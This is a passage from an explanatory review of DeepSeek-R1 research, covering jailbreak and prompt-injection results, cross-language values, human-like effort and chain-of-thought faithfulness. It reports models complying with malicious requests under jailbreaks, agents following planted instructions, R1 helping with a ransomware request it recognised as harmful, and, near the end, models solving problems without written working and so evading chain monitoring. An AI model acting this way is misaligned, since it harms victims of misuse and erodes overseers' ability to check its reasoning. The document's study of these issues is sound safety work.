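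Outside tests found the same weakness. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes an early test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, in which R1 blocked none of 50 HarmBench prompts. This result most likely differs from the 30% above because the Cisco test used attack techniques.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results for R1, its May 2025 update and a later DeepSeek model. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. There is little reason to doubt the 94%,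 which is close to DeepSeek's own unfiltered figure for the original R1, although the announcement is openly political and includes a minister's boast that "American AI dominates".

### Does reasoning training make models less safe?

Comparing R1 with V3 can't settle this. DeepSeek built both on the same base model but trained them differently afterwards, so R1's safety training may have been less effective. Marjanović and colleagues find R1's results unsurprising because it had no extensive safety training, although its last training round did reward safe behaviour.

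Other reasoning models can be much safer than R1. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, though some of that difference may come from filters around o3-mini.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts. Their headline safety score was 80% for the instruction-tuned models and 20% for models trained on a stronger model's reasoning chains. However, the pairs are less well matched than they look. DeepSeek made one of the reasoning models, its smallest R1-trained Qwen model, from a mathematics base model rather than from the instruction-tuned model used for comparison, so it never had that model's safety training.

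Their other results vary by training method. The toxicity score on neutral prompts was 17.7% for the ordinary models, 20.3% for models trained on a stronger model's chains, 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The models fine-tuned on worked reasoning also refused 82.7% of harmless ethics questions, which looks more like general damage to the models than a loss of safety alone. Models trained on a stronger model's chains leaked less private information than the ordinary ones.

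A cleaner design adds only reasoning training to a safety-trained model. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5 models and about 10,000 examples that contain no harmful content, to study how such training weakens existing safeguards. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several earlier reports that reasoning models without safety-specific reasoning training are less safe than the models they came from. It also finds that these models help with requests that they identify as harmful in their chains. R1's ransomware chain fits that description, so unsafe answers do not always result from a failure to recognise harm.

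Reasoning might instead improve safety, because a model can consider its rules before it answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to do this. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether longer reasoning helps a model resist attacks or whether an attack steers the reasoning from the start.

The content of the reasoning chains used in training seems to matter more for safety than whether a model writes chains at all. Yeonjun In, Wonjoong Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, report strong safety gains from fine-tuning reasoning models on only 1,000 examples with a different reasoning structure. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found limits to safety tuning in two versions of a small R1-trained model. Both were fully safe when a long text stated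 the harmful request outright, but when the model had to piece the request together from fragments, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

DeepSeek's newer models show a similar split. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Since R1, DeepSeek has evidently improved its models' refusal of direct requests, but not their resistance to attacks.

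### Moral questions in English, Chinese and Hindi

The Defining Issues Test is a psychological test that uses moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. For each dilemma, the person taking it rates 12 considerations by importance. The ratings give a score from 0 to 100. Low scores reflect reasoning based on self-interest, middle scores social convention, and high scores universal principles.

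R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. In earlier studies, GPT-4 scored about 56 in English and 49 in Chinese, so the gap between languages is not unique to R1. A lower score means only that a model gave less weight to what this theory of moral development ranks highest, not that it behaves worse.

Marjanović and colleagues also read R1's responses to these dilemmas and four others. The Chinese responses put more weight on collective harm, professional duty and social norms, while the English ones put more on individual harm, personal trust and individual needs. On a separate set of 90 questions about cultural values, R1's Chinese answers showed more loyalty to the group and more respect for hierarchy. These interpretations rest on a small sample and aren't entirely consistent, since the team reports elsewhere that R1 favoured professional duty over personal autonomy and kindness in both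 languages.

R1 also brought up China without being asked. In one dilemma, the invented country Auroria must decide whether to share its clean-energy technology with another, Gondoria. R1 answered yes in both English and Chinese, but the Chinese answer began with China's commitment to international cooperation. When asked in English which country will lead in AI, R1 gave the United States a slight edge over China. In Chinese, it praised the achievements of the Communist Party and named no leader. When asked in Hindi about seeking elders' blessings, R1 based its answer on Indian customs, though it wrote its reasoning chain in English.

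The team concludes that R1 reasons for longer in English than in Chinese. On the cultural questions, its English chains were mostly 500 to 700 tokens long, while it produced no chain for many of the Chinese questions. The missing chains show that R1 reasoned less often in Chinese, but they are little evidence of how long it reasons when it does. They also make the values in its answers harder to compare, because many of the English answers followed a chain and many of the Chinese ones did not.

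DeepSeek's usage notes warn that R1 models tend to skip reasoning on "certain queries", which can hurt their performance, and recommend forcing every response to begin with the marker that opens a chain. The notes don't name the queries or mention Chinese. The Thoughtology team doesn't report using this fix, and the empty chains suggest it didn't.

The topic may matter as much as the language. The printed Chinese answers without chains are often about politics and read like official statements, so R1 may have learned some of them as ready-made replies. But R1 also skipped its chain on the Chinese version of the question about elders' blessings, which is not a very sensitive topic. Forcing R1 to produce a chain in both languages, on both political and everyday questions, would help separate the effect of topic from that of language.

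Later tests confirm that language affects political answers. CAISI measured how often models agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. When asked in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking, a later Chinese reasoning model, agreed with about 26% of them, roughly the same as the May 2025 update of R1. Kimi agreed with only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

The pattern is less clear for safety. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found a considerable gap between Chinese and English across DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek translated its own safety questions into 50 languages and gave full marks for a safe answer, 80% for a refusal and nothing for an unsafe answer. Without the filter, R1 averaged 74.2% and V3 75.3%. On the original Chinese and English questions, the same scoring gives R1 about 74% and V3 about 81%. V3's lead almost disappears across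 the 50 languages because its score falls while R1's stays about the same.

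## Likeness to human thinking, and whether the chains show how answers arise

R1's reasoning chains read like a person thinking aloud, but R1 may have learned that style from its training examples. A better test is whether R1 uses more reasoning on what people find hard. Marjanović and colleagues ran this test with two kinds of sentence that psychologists use to study reading. DeepSeek did not train R1 specifically to interpret awkward grammar, so agreement with people here would be more surprising than agreement on mathematics.

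### Sentences that mislead readers

A garden-path sentence leads the reader into a wrong first interpretation. In "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", people tend to read "the secretary typed the memo", then reach "neared" and have to start again. The control version, "The memo neared completion while the secretary typed", prevents this misreading. The team tested R1 on 114 such pairs, each with a question. For this pair, the question was whether the secretary typed the memo. The right answer is "not necessarily" for both versions, because the secretary could have been typing something else.

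R1's chains averaged about 200 to 300 tokens longer for the garden-path sentences than for the controls, a statistically significant difference in all five runs. Chains were also longer on items that people more often got wrong. The rank correlation between chain length and human accuracy was −0.54 for the garden-path sentences and −0.60 for the controls (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings).

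The controls contain no garden path, yet their correlation is at least as strong, so something else must be making some items harder for both people and R1. The question is a likely cause, since either version can lead a reader to assume that the secretary was typing the memo. The people also had only five seconds to answer, which lowered their accuracy on both versions.

The second test used comparative illusions. "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did" sounds fine at first but makes no sense, because it compares a number of girls with one person. The control sentence ends "than boys did". For each of 48 pairs, the team asked R1 a question such as "Who graduated from high school last year?" R1's chains were on average more than 1,000 tokens longer for the illusions than for the controls. Earlier studies had found that people read such sentences more slowly, but the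 team had no human data to compare item by item.

Despite these results, Marjanović and colleagues doubt that R1's reasoning closely resembles human thinking. Its chains for the control sentences in the illusion test were most often around 1,000 tokens long, with a second cluster near 3,000. Both lengths seem far too long for a simple sentence. Many chains were repetitive, and R1 sometimes continued after reaching an answer. It also discussed at length whether a verb was transitive, while ordinary speakers understand such sentences without using grammatical terms. The team speculates that training on mathematics taught R1 to work by explicit rules, whereas people parse sentences largely by expectation.

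Some of this excess may come from the questions. "Who graduated?" has several acceptable answers, and R1 often got stuck choosing between them. Whether the secretary typed the memo depends on whether "typed" has an object, so discussing transitivity is at least relevant. Asking questions with one obvious answer about the control sentences would show whether R1 overthinks simple language.

### Response times and failed attempts

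Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT made a much broader comparison. Their preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four kinds of reasoning, and the version published in *PNAS* in November 2025 covered seven. They gave people and models the same problems and compared people's response times with the number of tokens in the models' chains. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

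*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the length of R1's chains correlated with human response times at 0.97 across task types and at an average of 0.57 between problems of the same type. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on seven averages and almost any measure of effort would put simple sums at one end and grid puzzles at the other. The second is more informative, and means that chain length accounts for about a third of the variation in human response times within a task (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

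Three critical responses followed. Vankov and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b barely changed its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote a long chain even for 2 + 2. They concluded that chain length may reflect a learned habit of verbosity. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. Yueqing Hu argued that a chain's text may help a model produce its next words without faithfully recording the computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming only a similarity in how effort is distributed, not a shared mechanism.

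Hu and Wang tested two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six of these tasks. Chain length correlated with human response times in every case, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.91, and the effort setting barely changed the correlation. But the setting also barely changed chain length on arithmetic, so this was a weak test of the effect of effort.

Their arithmetic results are better evidence that long chains are not just verbose. People took clearly longer on sums that required carrying when the numbers were written as digits, but not when they were written as words. The larger gpt-oss model's chain lengths showed the same pattern, which a general habit of writing too much would not produce.

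The way a model learns to reason also seems to affect how closely it matches people. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which the average correlation with human times was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for smaller models trained to imitate reasoning chains. Researchers often use the small R1-trained models because the full R1 is expensive to run, but these models may be poor substitutes for it in comparisons with people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) extends the main finding to abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for some evidence, and also reports that models and people tended to make similar errors.

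Agreement about which problems are hard leaves open what happens once a problem turns out to be hard. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the MIT team's data to find out. On 400 ARC puzzles, the rank correlation between chain length and human response time was only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models, and −0.05 for V3. Wang then measured whether failed attempts were longer than successful ones:

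d = (mean log duration of wrong attempts − mean log duration of right attempts) / pooled standard deviation

Duration means seconds for people and tokens for models. A positive d means failed attempts were longer. On the ARC puzzles, d was −0.10 for people and between 1.47 and 3.13 for the four models with the most data, including R1.

Hard puzzles take longer and cause more failures, so Wang then compared attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Wang suggests that people often give up when an attempt seems hopeless. Their recorded edits to the grid partly support this. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter 79, so some people stopped early while others worked hard and still failed.

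Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the results compare different models on the same puzzle and cannot show whether a given model's wrong attempts are longer than its correct ones. R1's 50 chains per AIME problem allow that comparison, and the wrong chains tended to be longer. V3 also wrote more when it was wrong on a test of relational reasoning, so the pattern may not be specific to models trained to reason.

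The results of that relational test were less clear. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups, though each model made only five to eight errors. After adjusting for length, Wang still found a repetition rate 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong chains than in right ones. This is firmer evidence that repetition accompanies failure than the figures for R1's mathematics, which did not separate repetition from length.

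### Drawing with text characters

Marjanović and colleagues also asked R1 to draw ASCII art, pictures made of letters and symbols. DeepSeek trained R1 on text alone, but R1 can read an ASCII drawing in its own chain and improve it. The chain should therefore show whether each draft builds on the last.

R1 first drew a dog, a house, a lacrosse stick and a disc golf basket using text characters. It planned sensibly, dividing the house into doors, windows and a roof and considering which characters would suit each part. But it usually started again instead of refining a draft, sometimes abandoning a good picture with a comment such as "maybe this is too complex, let me rethink this". For the lacrosse stick, R1 did reuse parts of earlier drafts, but the final picture still had a new net and a different handle.

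R1 often labeled the last draft in its chain as final and then gave a different picture as its answer. Its pictures of dogs were nearly identical to V3's, which suggests that both models were reproducing a picture from their training data.

The next task was to combine two things in one picture, such as a dog and a shark or a fish and an aeroplane. Responses averaged 7,200 characters, compared with 9,000 for single objects, although the team had expected them to be longer, with a draft of each part before the two were merged. These counts probably include the drawings, so fewer drafts would shorten a response even if R1 planned just as much. Its chain for an elephant-snake contained no drafts. One attempt at a fish-aeroplane began with a tiny picture with "AIRFISH" written across it. V3 did worse, often filling hundreds of lines with a repeated pattern.

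Finally, the team gave R1 a picture of two balls on a pool table and asked for ten more frames showing a collision. In one chain, ball A moves with velocity (4, 1) towards ball B, which is at rest, and the line between their centres points along (12, 3). R1 normalises this direction, takes a dot product and correctly works out the speed that passes to B. It would be much easier to notice that (12, 3) is three times (4, 1), so the collision is head-on and, since the balls are equal, A stops and B leaves with A's velocity.

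R1 usually got the equations right in these tests, but its pictures were mostly wrong. It used more than three times as many tokens as it did for the still pictures, and sometimes produced thousands without drawing anything. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that it relies too heavily on formal mathematics when a step-by-step simulation would be more efficient.

DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology adds the caveat that R1 may understand the scene but be unable to show it, because it must draw one character at a time in a single sequence. Asking for the coordinates of each ball in every frame would have tested R1's understanding of the physics separately from its ability to draw.

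Based on results like these, the team places R1 between the two modes of thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized: System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The team suggests "System 1.5" because R1 reasons at length but is poor at choosing an approach or monitoring its progress. The label reflects their impression of R1's weaknesses, not a measurement on a scale between the two systems.

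### What a chain is evidence of

R1 sometimes produces drawings that do not match the reasoning chains before them, so its answers do not always follow from its chains. Marjanović and colleagues say that stronger claims would need deeper study, and researchers still disagree about how much a chain reveals about the way a model reaches its answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring a model's chain for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The chain can be useful for this even if it doesn't fully account for the model's computation, because a written plan to cheat is worth knowing about whatever else happens inside the model.

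Others argue that a chain can be a misleading explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model that says yes to any question about prime numbers, whatever its chain contains. Even the MIT researchers who found the likeness in effort doubt that the thinking happens in the chain. De Varda points out that chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and infers that the real computation probably happens inside the model in an abstract, non-linguistic form.

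A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the chain never mentions it, the test counts the chain as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such a chain may only be incomplete, since no short text can describe everything a large network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed this test were faithful by other measures. This is a good reason not to call every omission a deception, but a reader who needs to know about the hint still can't learn about it from the chain.

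Humans also describe their own reasoning badly, and some people cite this in defense of the chains. They argue that demanding complete faithfulness from a model sets a higher bar than we set for people, an argument Jessica (2026) examines in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*. This may be a fair point about whether to use the word "reasoning", but it gives no reason to trust a chain as an explanation, because an unreliable human account is weak evidence too.

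Changing a chain and observing what follows tests more directly what the text does. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (February 2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* with nine open models. R1 was not among them, but several smaller models trained on its output were. The researchers took 600 competition mathematics problems that all the models had solved and cut each chain at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. At the cut they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, or rewording the whole chain so far. The model then continued eight times, and they counted it as robust on that problem if at least five answers were right.

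Most models recovered almost every time, though early changes did more harm and the smallest model recovered least. After a passage about slavery appeared in the middle of an algebra problem, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to its two-digit number. Expressions of doubt normally make up about 15% of sentences in these chains. They became much more common right after most of the changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences. So rechecking can help when there is an error to fix, though most rechecking in ordinary chains changes nothing.

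Rewording damaged accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to preserve the content. The reworded text expressed doubt less often, in about 7% of sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style. The chains became about 60% shorter in three of the R1-trained models but grew in two other models. The researchers conclude that doubt helps models recover. On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after each change raised the share of robust results by up to 20.5 percentage points when the change was the start of an unrelated chain, but by less than 4 points for every other change.

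In another test, one model finished a chain that a different model had started, and robustness depended far more on which model finished the chain than on which one started it. QwQ-32B, a strong model, was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued chains from the weakest model. The weakest model was robust on 67.1% when it continued chains from QwQ-32B, only slightly more than the 65.3% it reached with its own chains.

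These results partly support both positions. The wording of a chain affects what the model does next. But a model can read a false step and still reach the right answer, so a step's presence in the chain doesn't show that the answer depends on it. All nine models had already solved every problem, and most changes left the earlier steps intact, which made recovery easier. The effects might be larger on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

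An R1 reasoning chain is good evidence of what the model wrote and considered, such as its remark that Oslo lies far south of the Arctic Circle. It is weaker evidence of why R1 gave its answer, and even weaker evidence of what R1 did not take into account.

That last limit matters more for newer models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The institute still considers monitoring useful but, as 凤凰网科技 reports, sees no sign of the decline reversing by itself. If it continues, researchers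 who study new models by reading their chains will see a shrinking share of the work behind the answers.
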